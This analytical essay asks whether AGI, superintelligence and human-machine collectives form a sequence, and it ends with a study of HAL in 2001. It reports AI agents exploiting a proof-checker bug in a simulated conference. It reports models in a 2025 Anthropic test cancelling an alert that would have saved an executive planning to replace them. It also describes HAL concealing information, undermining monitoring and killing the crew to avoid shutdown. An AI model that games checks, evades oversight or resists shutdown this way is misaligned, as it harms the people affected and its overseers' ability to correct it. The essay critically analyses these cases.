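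Adding members brings more ideas but also more communication. Five people who all talk to one another have 10 connections, while 50 people have 1,225. Extra members also add little information if they make similar mistakes. When a group averages numerical estimates, $n$ members whose errors all have a correlation of $\rho$ are as accurate as this many independent members:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

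If a thousand copies of an AI model have errors with a correlation of 0.5, together they are only about as accurate as two independent estimators. With a correlation of 0.1, they are about as accurate as ten. Adding one different model, or one well-informed person, can therefore be better than adding another thousand copies.

The proportion of AI members also seems to matter. In 2017 Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis placed a few simple bots in networks of people trying to coordinate their choices. The bots sometimes acted at random, which helped the people get out of arrangements where they were stuck. Hemmatian and colleagues report that when people become the minority, trust and shared understanding suffer and performance falls.

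Their other predictions about mixed groups are mostly conjectures. One is that an AI at the centre of a network would help the group agree faster. This would be useful for arranging a delivery schedule, but risky if the group had not yet found a good solution to a hard problem. Another is that the slow links between people and AI limit the whole group's speed, however fast the AI agents are.

### Human-computer chess teams

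Chess shows how a successful partnership between a person and a machine can change as the machine improves. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalls playing 32 chess computers at the same time in Hamburg in 1985 and winning every game. He lost to Deep Blue twelve years later.

In 1998 Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where each player could consult a computer, similar to the human-computer chess that Vinge had proposed. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess, but this match ended 3–3. The computers had removed much of Kasparov's advantage in calculation. León held matches of this kind until 2002, according to *The Rise and Fall*.

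A 2005 "freestyle" chess tournament allowed any combination of people and computers, including computers alone. In a passage reproduced in Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess*, Kasparov wrote that a strong player with a fairly weak laptop could beat Hydra, a chess supercomputer. Two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won the tournament, beating grandmasters with better equipment. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with computers mattered more than the strength of either the player or the machine.

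One tournament is weak evidence for such a general rule, but the method made sense at the time. Chess programs had different weaknesses, so players knew to look more closely where the programs disagreed. People also understood some long-term plans that the programs missed.

As chess programs improved, players had fewer opportunities to improve on their moves. If a program finds the best move in 99 out of 100 positions, a player who overrules it in five of those 100 is wrong at least four times. In 2017 AlphaZero mastered chess by playing against itself, without studying any human games.

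People still play alongside programs in correspondence chess, where they may have days to choose each move. They decide which openings to play, which programs to use and which positions to analyse for longer. But nearly all games between the leading players are now draws, so a person can add little. In *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, Collins quotes Kasparov's later view that for the rest of history "machines will be better than humans at chess".

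The human share may shrink more slowly in fields other than chess. Chess players and programs can both see the whole board, so a person has no information that the program lacks. In medicine, a doctor may notice that a patient is hiding a drinking problem, which even a perfect analysis of the medical records might miss.

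## Whether the three tiers form a sequence

In chess, humans contributed less to human-machine teams as the programs improved. This fits poorly with the popular view that the three tiers form a sequence ending with the human-machine collective. That view combines the claim that AGI leads to superintelligence with the claim that a human-machine collective comes after superintelligence or ranks above it. Either claim could be true without the other. AGI might become superintelligent within a few years with little human help, or people and machines might become superintelligent together before anyone builds an AGI.

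### Good's intelligence explosion

The best-known argument that machines will go far beyond human intelligence is the one I. J. Good gave in 1965. It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would be far better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any person could.
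4. Those machines could design even better ones, and so on.

Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Vinge's *Technological Singularity* quotes his view that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good also thought such a machine would probably exist by the end of the twentieth century.

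The argument starts with a machine that is already superintelligent, so it doesn't show that AGI would lead to one. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, adds the missing stages by arguing that there will be AI as intelligent as an average person, then AI more intelligent than any person, and then AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He expects each of the last two stages to follow the one before it within decades, unless a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops it.

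Whether human-level AI leads to more intelligent AI depends partly on whether people can keep improving the method used to build it. A couple can create a human-level intelligence by having a child, but they can't create a much greater one by having more children. Chalmers expects human-level AI to come from methods that people can keep improving, as AI has so far.

Good's third step has a gap, because he compares the machine with one person at a time, while thousands of people design today's AI systems and the chips they run on. A machine could be a better designer than any one of these people and still design worse machines than all of them together. It might not stay behind the group for long, since its owners could run thousands of copies of it.

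The fourth step has a more serious gap. Even if each machine can design a better one, the improvements may get smaller. Toby Walsh gives an example in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). If a system's intelligence starts at 100 and rises by 50, then 25, then 12.5 and so on, it can improve forever without reaching 200. If each generation is instead 10% more intelligent than the last, the 25th successor is almost eleven times as intelligent as the original. Good's argument doesn't show which of these would happen.

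### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Chalmers argues that the improvements would not shrink, because an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence is that Alan Turing was only somewhat more capable than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He also objects that intelligence is not the same as skill at designing computers. Some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to do what he did.

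Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but gives five reasons to doubt that their intelligence would then explode. One is that such a strong claim needs strong evidence. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Rapid growth often slows before reaching such extremes. A 1960 model implied that the world's population would be infinite by 2026, but the population is a little over eight billion.

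Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. Adjusted for inflation, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty new drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling between 1971 and 2014, but research productivity fell eighteenfold, and the doubling continued only because companies put far more people and money into research.

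The reply is that AI research could produce its own researchers. A new drug doesn't create more chemists, but a more efficient AI system lets a company run more AI researchers on the same computers. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how this changes a standard economic model of research:

$$\dot{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the efficiency of AI, $\dot{A}$ is how fast it is improving, $L$ is the amount of research labour and $\delta$ is how productive each researcher is. The number $\lambda$ is at most 1, and is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The number $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed supply of computing power $C$, then $L = CA$, and the equation becomes:

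$$\dot{A} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

The percentage growth rate now rises over time if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. With $\lambda$ at 0.7, every doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 15% if $\beta$ is 0.5, and lowers it by about 13% if $\beta$ is 0.9. So progress can accelerate even though ideas are getting harder to find, but nobody knows the right values of $\lambda$ and $\beta$ for AI research. Ord also notes that this is a model of efficiency. A company that could run a million mediocre researchers instead of a thousand would have had an efficiency explosion without any of them becoming more intelligent.

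Thorstad's third objection is that one slow step, such as waiting for experiments, can hold up everything else. Ord reaches a related conclusion by looking at how long each round of improvement takes. If the first round takes two years and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into four years. But if training a new system always takes at least a week, at most 52 successive generations fit into a year. Ord thinks it more plausible that progress would speed up for a while, settle at a fast but steady percentage rate, and finally level off.

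Growth also has physical limits. Thorstad points out that some transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, so they can't keep shrinking for long. This is a good reason to expect progress to stop somewhere, but not to expect it to stop near the human level. Chalmers thinks the brain is unlikely to be near the limit of what physics allows.

Thorstad's last objection is that performance rises much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, for instance, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in ratings.

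Ord replies that the choice of scale determines whether such gains look linear. In the usual chess rating system, a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score ten times as much as the opponent, and a player with an 800-point lead a hundred times as much. Steady gains in rating are therefore exponential gains in the odds of winning. This weakens Thorstad's objection, but it also makes it unclear what people mean when they say that intelligence is growing exponentially.

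Thorstad makes a strong case against assuming an explosion, but AGI could lead to superintelligence without one. He calculates that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. He considers this too slow for an explosion, but it would still be extremely fast by historical standards. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson reply similarly in *Rebooting the Singularity* that a weaker version of the hypothesis is much easier to defend and almost as worrying for safety.

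### DeepMind's four routes

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI, one of which is recursive self-improvement. Developers could follow several at once, and progress on one could help with the others.

- **Scaling.** Developers could use more computing power and data to train larger models, or run existing ones faster and in greater numbers. Brute force alone achieves little, since even the best chess programs examine only a tiny fraction of the possible games. But a billion human-level systems, each thinking much faster than a person, might already amount to a superintelligence.
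- **New methods.** Researchers could find better designs or ways of training. This is the hardest route to forecast, because anyone who could describe the breakthrough in detail would already have made much of it.
- **Groups of AI agents.** Many AGIs could work together as an automated company, or trade with one another in a market.
- **Recursive self-improvement.** AI could improve its own code and chips, produce knowledge that later systems learn from, or divide work more efficiently and use the savings to expand. Genewein and colleagues compare these with genetic evolution, culture and the division of labour. Einstein had the physics textbooks he needed, but he couldn't have developed general relativity if he had spent his days farming.

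They also list seven bottlenecks that could slow progress, with a possible remedy for each:

| Bottleneck | What could go wrong | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good new material for training | Simulations and data that AI systems generate |
| Resources | Money, chips or electricity can't keep up | Income from AI and more efficient systems |
| Neural networks | Today's kind of AI can't reach AGI | New methods |
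| Harder research | Each advance takes more work than the last | AI researchers |
| Abstraction | Systems that learned human concepts can't form new ones | Learning directly from experiments |
| Evaluation | Nobody can reliably judge work beyond human level | AI that helps to check other AI |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to limits on development | Competition between companies and countries |

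The last "remedy" would help only progress, and might be very bad for people.

Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how severe each bottleneck will be, but think the growing difficulty of research may be a fairly minor bottleneck. To offset the eighteenfold fall in the productivity of chip research, companies needed eighteen times as many researchers, each of whom took years to train. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, a company could run eighteen times as many AI researchers at the same cost after about fifteen months. This calculation covers only the researchers' thinking, and they would still have to wait for experiments.

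Forming new abstractions could be a more fundamental problem. Genewein and colleagues doubt that a modern language model trained only on pre-Newtonian science could arrive at general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation. If AI can recombine human ideas but not form basic new ones, individual systems might stay near the human level, though a large group of them could still achieve a great deal.

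### What growth in effective compute does not show

The tenfold figure comes from combining three trends. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, spending on AI computing grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms make the same computing power go about three times as far:

$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25$$

Genewein and colleagues round this down to tenfold growth a year. If that continued for ten years, effective compute would grow by a factor of ten billion. Companies could then run more copies of an AI system than there are people on Earth for every copy they can run today.

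Researchers measure improvements in algorithms by how much less computing a system needs to reach a fixed level of performance. The factor of three therefore describes how quickly existing abilities come to need less computing. A ten-billion-fold gain on this measure would not mean that AI was ten billion times as capable.

The extra compute could improve capability a little or a lot. If every tenfold increase in compute added five points to a test score, ten years of growth would add only fifty points. Capability could instead rise in proportion to compute. Genewein and colleagues think either could happen, or something in between.

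The growth may not last. If spending rose 2.5-fold every year for a decade, a company that now spends $10 billion a year would be spending about $95 trillion a year, nearly the output of the world economy. Even if spending stopped growing, Genewein and colleagues expect the cost of running a given system to fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. This could transform the economy even if the best systems never became more intelligent.

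### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Kavukcuoglu knows more about this than most people, but has an interest in making the company's progress sound impressive.

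The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the plausible range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times the speed from March 2024 to October 2025, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Readers can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

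A test by the research group Epoch AI gave a less impressive result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, in which AI agents had to invent a way to improve the training of AI models. Epoch AI compared their attempts with a method that human researchers had recently published and the agents had never seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved at most 15% of that method's improvement, although they ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. These results are early and rely on a comparison with a single human invention.

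The two findings are compatible because AI can greatly speed up research by writing code and running experiments, even if people still come up with most of the important new ideas. In August 2026 Axios reported that people at AI companies still chose research goals, checked results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

Doubling the speed of research is also not the same as an intelligence explosion, which would require each improvement in AI to speed up the next one by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research. Some of that research also depends on laboratory work, such as developing better chips. AI has helped less with laboratory experiments than with other scientific work, according to Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

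So far, the systems improving AI are companies in which people and machines do research together, not an AGI or a superintelligence working alone. If such companies build a superintelligence, a human-machine collective will have come before it.

### Does the collective come last?

Bostrom counts the collective as one of three forms of superintelligence, so he doesn't place it after superintelligence either. In his 2014 book he adds that each form could eventually develop the technology to create the other two, so any of them could come first.

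*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) gives the collective a much more important place and rejects the idea of a single machine that improves itself until it is godlike. It argues that great advances in intelligence have always come from new forms of social organisation. Language let each generation build on what earlier ones had learned. Writing, law and bureaucracy then allowed institutions to do things that none of their members understood. A Sumerian scribe who recorded grain deliveries, for example, did not need to know how the whole economy worked.

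They expect the next advance to be social as well. In their view, intelligence will grow "like a city", with billions of people and eventually trillions of AI agents working in constantly changing groups. One person might direct many agents in the morning and share a single AI with hundreds of colleagues in the afternoon.

History suggests that what people can do depends partly on the society they grow up in, because a newborn from 10,000 years ago could probably have become a surgeon if she had grown up today. But chimpanzees also live in groups, so differences between human and chimpanzee brains must matter too.

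Past advances also involved people because no one else could take part. Even if greater intelligence always comes from many minds working together, those minds need not be human. Evans and colleagues show that AI learned from human culture, since language models train on what people have written. But AI may not always need human partners, just as a student who learned everything from a teacher may later work without one.

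Genewein and colleagues describe how a society of AI agents might work without people. The head of a company with 100,000 employees can't talk to them all and relies on layers of managers, whose summaries leave out information. An AI chief executive could communicate directly with all 100,000 AI employees. The employees could also be copies of the same program, which might make it easier for them to agree on aims, though they would tend to make the same mistakes.

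Such a group could go wrong quickly. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents attended a simulated mathematics conference and tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Other agents soon copied the trick. Some objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. A human referee might have noticed the problem, or an AI referee with the power to intervene might have stopped it.

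Evans and colleagues want people to remain in the system partly for this reason. They compare it with a constitution in which branches of government check one another, and argue that no concentration of intelligence should regulate itself. This is a strong reason for people to stay involved, but a much weaker reason to expect that they will. A company that waits for human approval may lose business to one that doesn't. Evans and colleagues also give an example in which an AI at the labour department checks a company's hiring software, so a machine does much of the checking as well.

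### "Societies of thought" inside one model

Evans and colleagues also argue that even a single AI model reasons like a group. Their evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which Evans and Agüera y Arcas co-wrote. The paper examines reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models and to similar models without reasoning training. They used another AI to look for signs of conversation in the written reasoning. Sequences of questions and answers were about 35 percentage points more common in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 than in that of DeepSeek-V3, its ordinary counterpart. Shifts of perspective were 21 points more common. Both figures are adjusted for the longer output of reasoning models. On a chemistry problem, R1's reasoning included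 alternatives and objections to its own assumptions, while V3's had neither and led to a wrong answer.

To test whether the conversational style helped, the researchers strengthened an internal feature of a smaller model that is associated with expressing surprise in conversation, and the model's accuracy improved. In another experiment, they rewarded small models only for correct answers in the right format, yet their outputs still came to include more self-questioning. Models first trained on dialogues improved faster than those first trained on monologues, especially early in training.

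This is good evidence that questioning one's own reasoning helps, but weak evidence that the model contains a society. One person can also question their own reasoning, as a child does when checking long division. The members of a real group know different things and make different mistakes, whereas the voices in a model's reasoning all draw on the same training. If the model never learned that a bridge had closed, none of the voices can supply that fact. Kim and colleagues themselves describe the conversation as a simulation.

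Even if a reasoning model were a society, it would contain no people, so the study supports the claim that intelligence is social more than the claim that it will be hybrid.

### Are companies and science already superintelligent?

If superintelligence only requires being more capable than any individual at some important work, an aircraft manufacturer is already superintelligent, because it can design an airliner and no individual could do that alone. The grain administration of ancient Sumer would also have been superintelligent. Superintelligence would then have come thousands of years before AGI, the reverse of the usual sequence.

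Stricter definitions exclude both companies and science. Good's requires a machine that far surpasses every individual at every intellectual activity. Some writers call bureaucracies and markets a kind of artificial intelligence, but even if a company counts as a machine, one with 100,000 people would not meet this definition. It can at least match its best employee at any task by assigning the task to that person, but it won't understand a joke much better than a single funny employee does.

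Bostrom's objection that companies and science are not intellects is more convincing for science, which contains far more knowledge than any company but is less like a single mind. A company's board can set its aims and correct contradictory policies, which makes the company a group agent. Nobody has that role in science, so physicists can use two theories for decades without knowing how to reconcile them.

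Today's scientific community isn't a collective superintelligence in the sense of Bostrom's 2014 book either, because it would have to far outperform every existing intelligence, including itself. It fails DeepMind's standard for a similar reason. Genewein and colleagues nevertheless write that human intelligence combines into "superintelligent social and organizational entities". They must be using the word more loosely there, since their own definition requires a superintelligence to outperform these organisations.

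### Capability and composition

A table of examples helps show why the three tiers are not a sequence. Capability here means general ability, so a chess computer counts as below human.

| | One machine | Many machines | People with machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Below human** | Deep Blue | Traffic lights that adjust to one another | A call centre whose staff may only read out a simple program's answers |
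| **Human-level** | GPT-6 Astra, by looser definitions of AGI | A team of AI agents that does the work of one good employee (imagined) | A radiologist with a diagnostic program |
| **Far beyond human** | A simulated brain running 10,000 times faster than a person's (imagined) | An automated company of a million AGIs (imagined) | A worldwide network that outthinks every university (imagined) |

In this table, AGI and superintelligence are rows because they are levels of capability, while the human-machine collective is a column because it describes what a system is made of. A collective could in principle reach either level, so it is not a stage that follows superintelligence.

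Some systems don't fit into one cell. An aircraft manufacturer belongs between the bottom two rows of the right-hand column, because it is far better than any individual at some things but not others. The line between one machine and many is also unclear, since companies run millions of copies of the same model. Every example in the bottom row is imaginary.

A system can reach that row in several ways. DeepMind's routes go down the columns for machines. Vinge's network of computers and users, which "wakes up", would go down the right-hand column without anyone first building a human-level machine. A system can also move between columns within a row. If an insurance company gradually replaced all its staff with AI agents and its work stayed equally good, it would move from the right-hand column to the middle one.

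### Is setting the aims enough?

The insurance company might keep its human shareholders, who would decide its purpose. It would still be a human-machine collective if making that decision counts as taking part.

A human-machine collective solves problems as a unit, so its people have to contribute something to the solution. A patient who asks an AI system for a cure sets the aim but is not part of the system that finds it. One way to check whether people contribute is to remove them once they have given their instructions and see whether the results get worse.

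But setting aims can itself require a lot of thought. Suppose a town asks an AI to design a new centre. The residents first say they want more parking, then see what that would do to the market square and change their minds. Their reactions give the AI information it didn't have, which improves the final plan. The residents are helping to solve the problem, so they and the AI are a human-machine collective.

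The residents' contribution would shrink if the AI learned to predict their reactions. If it always knew what they would decide after careful thought, asking them would no longer improve the plan. The town might still hold a vote, because the residents have a right to decide what happens there, but the vote would give the plan authority without making it more intelligent.

In that case the residents could still belong to a group agent with the AI, because a group agent has aims as well as judgements, and the residents would supply the aims even if the AI made all the judgements. Voters similarly belong to a democratic state, although most never draft a law. A superintelligence in this arrangement would be part of a human-machine agent, but the intelligence would be entirely artificial.

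## How 2001: A Space Odyssey presents machine intelligence

In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, a computer called HAL 9000 runs a spaceship and knows the real purpose of its voyage. Officials on Earth chose that purpose and kept it from the two astronauts on duty, who were supposed to be in charge of HAL.

*2001* is both a film by Stanley Kubrick and a novel by Arthur C. Clarke, who developed the story together. The novel came out in 1968, about two months after the film. In it, Clarke explains much that Kubrick deliberately left mysterious.

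HAL fits the definition of AGI well, and the aliens who guide human evolution fit the definition of superintelligence fairly well. The "Star Child" of the final scene doesn't fit the third category, collective human-machine intelligence.

### The story

The film opens in prehistory, when a black slab, or monolith, appears among a group of ape-like human ancestors. Soon afterwards they start using bones as weapons. Around 2000, people dig up another monolith, buried on the Moon four million years earlier. It sends a radio signal towards Jupiter.

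Eighteen months later, the spaceship Discovery is on its way to Jupiter, with David Bowman and Frank Poole awake and three scientists in hibernation. HAL reports that a part of the ship's antenna is about to fail, but the astronauts find nothing wrong with it, and an identical computer on Earth indicates that HAL has made a mistake. Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a pod, where HAL can't hear them, and agree to disconnect HAL if it proves to be wrong, but HAL reads their lips.

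HAL kills Poole during a spacewalk, turns off the hibernating scientists' life support and refuses to let Bowman back in after he goes out to rescue Poole. Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock and disconnects HAL. A recorded message then tells him about the signal. Near Jupiter he finds a third monolith, travels through a tunnel of coloured light and arrives in an elegant bedroom, where he grows old. He then turns into the Star Child, a glowing foetus floating in space above the Earth.

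In the novel the ship goes to Saturn, and HAL tries to kill Bowman by opening the airlocks and letting out the air.

### Is HAL an AGI?

A television presenter in the film says that HAL can reproduce, or at least mimic, "most of the activities of the human brain". This is close to a definition of AGI, and several scenes support the description.

HAL talks naturally, gives an interview and raises its own doubts about the mission. When Bowman shows it a sketch, HAL recognises one of the hibernating scientists and remarks that Bowman's drawing has improved. HAL must therefore remember his earlier sketches, so it has the lasting memory that GPT-5 lacked.

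The lip-reading is more surprising, because HAL sees the astronauts from the side. According to *Happy Birthday, HAL* (Garfinkel, 1997), Clarke believed that no computer would ever be able to read lips, and the scene is in the film only because Kubrick insisted.

HAL also beats Poole at chess. Narrow AI can do this too, so the win alone is little evidence of general intelligence. But Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's creators, thought HAL's style of play was revealing. He analysed the game in *HAL's Legacy* (1997), a book edited by the computer scientist David Stork in which experts compared HAL with real computers. *HAL Origins* reproduces parts of it.

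Campbell noticed that HAL plays a slightly inferior move that sets a trap for someone of Poole's ability. Deep Blue chose moves on the assumption that its opponents would always find the best reply, so it did not normally set such traps. Later, HAL chooses a winning line that takes one move longer than necessary, as people often do once they are sure of winning. Campbell concluded that HAL plays like a human and understands how humans think.

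A simpler explanation for the human style is that Kubrick copied the moves from a real game between two people in Hamburg. Viewers learn more from the scene about Poole, who resigns without checking HAL's analysis. If he had checked, he might have noticed that HAL misstates one move, saying "Queen to Bishop Three" instead of "Queen to Bishop Six". Campbell didn't know whether this was a slip by the filmmakers or an early hint that HAL could make mistakes.

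HAL counts as AGI under most definitions because it has broad abilities and can run a whole ship. A few scenes can't prove that it could handle situations the film doesn't show, but viewers are clearly meant to assume it could.

Clarke makes a stronger claim in the novel, where he treats HAL's ability to pass the Turing test as settling whether it can think. HAL passes easily, as the LitCharts study guide to *2001* notes. The test now looks much easier than Clarke supposed. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego, people held five-minute text conversations with a person and with GPT-4.5, which was told to play a particular kind of character. They took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, although it could not have run a spaceship as HAL does.

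The film presents HAL as intelligent but leaves open whether it is conscious. Bowman tells the interviewer that HAL acts as if it has real emotions, but that he doesn't think anyone can truthfully say whether it does.

### Is it more than an AGI?

The television presenter also says that HAL works far faster and more reliably than a brain. HAL itself calls computers of its type "foolproof and incapable of error".

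In *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (Dennett and Stork, 2020), an essay from *HAL's Legacy* with a new introduction by Stork, the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls HAL's supposed infallibility the weakest point in Clarke's story. HAL's name comes from "heuristically programmed algorithmic computer", and a heuristic is a rule of thumb that usually works. A chess program that ignores unpromising moves to save time will occasionally ignore the best one. Any machine that takes such shortcuts must sometimes be wrong. Alan Turing argued in the 1940s that a machine can't be both infallible and intelligent.

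Both an AGI and a superintelligence can make mistakes, but HAL's are too basic for a superintelligence. In the film, HAL controls the ship's doors, pods and air, and its only opponent is Bowman, who has no helmet. Yet it fails to allow for the ship's emergency airlock. In the novel, Bowman survives by reaching an emergency shelter with its own oxygen and a spacesuit, which HAL should also have known about.

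HAL had nearly every advantage over Bowman, so its lack of hands doesn't excuse its defeat in the way that starting with only a king would excuse a chess champion's loss to a beginner. It could have let Bowman in, apologised and waited for a better opportunity. A superintelligence would also need social skills, but HAL is hopeless at talking Bowman out of disconnecting it. Although it has killed four people, it assures him that it still has the greatest enthusiasm for the mission.

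HAL is superhuman at chess and lip-reading but unimpressive at planning. Campbell calls it "vastly superior in intelligence" to Poole, which the chess game suggests but HAL's planning does not.

### Why HAL breaks down

The film gives viewers the facts but not the explanation. The recorded message reveals that HAL was the only one on duty who knew the mission's purpose, and viewers can decide for themselves whether the secret had anything to do with the murders. Clarke explains the breakdown in the novel:

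1. HAL's designers built it to handle information accurately, without distorting or hiding anything.
2. The mission's planners ordered it to hide the purpose of the voyage from Bowman and Poole.
3. HAL could not reconcile "truth, and concealment of truth", and began to make mistakes without realising it.
4. The astronauts considered disconnecting it. HAL had never slept, so it couldn't imagine waking up again, and it defended itself.

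HAL's first serious mistake concerns the antenna that links the ship to Earth. Clarke hints that HAL had a motive. Mission Control used the link to monitor HAL, and HAL wanted to break it but could not admit this even to itself.

The identical computer on Earth had no crew to deceive and didn't make the same mistake. This fits Clarke's explanation better than a design flaw, which both machines would have shared. But a fault in HAL's own circuits would explain the difference equally well, and Dennett mentions a microchip damaged by cosmic rays as one possibility.

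Dennett also offers HAL a legal defence. Bowman did not kill HAL, because he removed its memory units without destroying them, but HAL may not have known that disconnection was reversible. It also had orders to continue the mission alone in an extreme emergency. If it believed that disconnection would ruin the mission, it faced the same choice as a person who values a cause above everything else. This might excuse HAL for resisting Bowman, but it hardly excuses killing three sleeping people.

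Ford and Hayes (1997), in *What's Wrong With HAL?*, blame HAL's designers for making it too human. They argue that HAL became paranoid because its relationship with the crew broke down, which could happen only to a machine that imitated human thinking very closely. They would prefer AI to be a tool that extends people's abilities, as Deep Blue would for a weak chess player.

But a machine could do what HAL did without human emotions. If it has orders to keep a secret and to tell the crew the truth, killing the crew satisfies both, since nobody is left to deceive. In 2025 Anthropic put AI models from several companies in an invented scenario where an executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a room without enough oxygen. Most of the models were willing, at least some of the time, to cancel the emergency alert that would have saved the executive's life. The scenario was extremely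 contrived, and the result doesn't show how often models would behave like this in ordinary use. But it does show that a system can make a choice similar to HAL's without being as human as HAL.

In *2001*, a late 1996 interview in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, the film critic Roger Ebert asked Clarke whether HAL had suffered a programming error or a human emotion such as jealousy. Clarke chose neither. The 1984 film sequel, *2010: The Year We Make Contact*, which Kubrick did not work on, attributes HAL's behavior to the secret it had to keep. HAL's creator restarts it and eventually admits that it will probably be destroyed if it helps the new crew escape. HAL thanks him for telling the truth and helps them anyway.

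Discovery's crew is also a human-machine collective, since people and a computer run the ship together. It fails because the planners gave its members different information about their shared aim, whereas most such groups fail because people trust the machine too much or too little.

### Good and Minsky as advisers

In a memo of 22 September 1965, included in the BFI's *Stanley Kubrick seeks ‘mad computer expert’*, Kubrick asked a colleague to find a "mad computer expert" to advise on dialogue and jargon. He wanted someone forward-looking, not a "stick-in-the-mud". His advisers came to include I. J. Good, who had published his argument about the intelligence explosion that year, and Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer at MIT.

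Kubrick consulted Good, as The Guardian's obituary *Irving John "Jack" Good* mentions, but what Good told him is much less clear. An article from the archives of Virginia Tech, where Good later taught, says only that HAL "presumably" owed much to him. HAL differs from the machine Good had described because it doesn't far surpass people at everything. It also never designs a better computer, so the story contains no intelligence explosion.

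Minsky's part is better documented because he described it himself in Web of Stories' *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*. Kubrick first came to him to ask about using computer graphics in the film, but decided that animators could do better, and they drew HAL's screen displays by hand. Kubrick also asked whether computers would be able to speak coherently by 2001. Minsky replied that their voices would be very good but that they probably wouldn't understand much of what they said. This was a good forecast for the real 2001, but Kubrick ignored it and portrayed HAL as understanding everything.

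Clarke's novel names both advisers, Minsky and Good, in its fictional account of how HAL was built. In a passage quoted by Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, Clarke writes that the two showed in the 1980s how neural networks could generate themselves by following a learning program. In the story, engineers could then grow an artificial brain much as a human brain develops, but nobody would ever know exactly how a particular one worked.

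This closely resembles how companies make AI now. They train neural networks on huge amounts of data, and even the developers understand only part of what happens inside them. It is also slightly ironic, because Minsky co-wrote a famous 1969 book about the limitations of simple neural networks.

### HAL and the AI of 2026

When *HAL's Legacy* came out, Stork judged that computers had matched or surpassed HAL at narrowly defined tasks such as chess, but were far behind it in understanding language and in common sense. The roboticist Takeo Kanade illustrated the difference to Garfinkel with the scene in which HAL notices that Bowman has gone outside without his helmet. Kanade could probably have written a program to detect that particular helmet, but not one that recognised helmets in general.

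| Ability | Experts' view in 1997 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Better than all but a few dozen grandmasters | Far better than any human |
| Recognising speech | Close to HAL | Routine |
| Speaking naturally | Adequate only for short phrases | Often hard to distinguish from a person |
| Lip-reading | Nowhere near HAL | Better than professionals in some tests |
| Describing any scene | Among the last abilities computers would gain | Usually good, with some odd mistakes |
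| Conversation and common sense | Far behind HAL | Similar to HAL in most conversations, but less consistent |
| Running a ship | Planning still weak | Nobody has given an AI sole charge of a crewed spaceship |

Clarke had doubts about HAL's lip-reading, but in 2016 a program from Oxford University and DeepMind recognized about half the words in silent clips of BBC television, compared with about a quarter for a professional lip-reader. HAL's task was harder, because the speakers in those clips were mostly facing the camera.

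The most important remaining difference between HAL and current AI systems is probably reliability. HAL looks after a ship for months before anything goes wrong, and nobody has yet shown that current systems could do the same. But nothing in the film suggests that HAL could prove famous mathematical conjectures, as AI systems in 2026 have. A partial ordering would probably rank neither HAL nor the best of these systems above the other.

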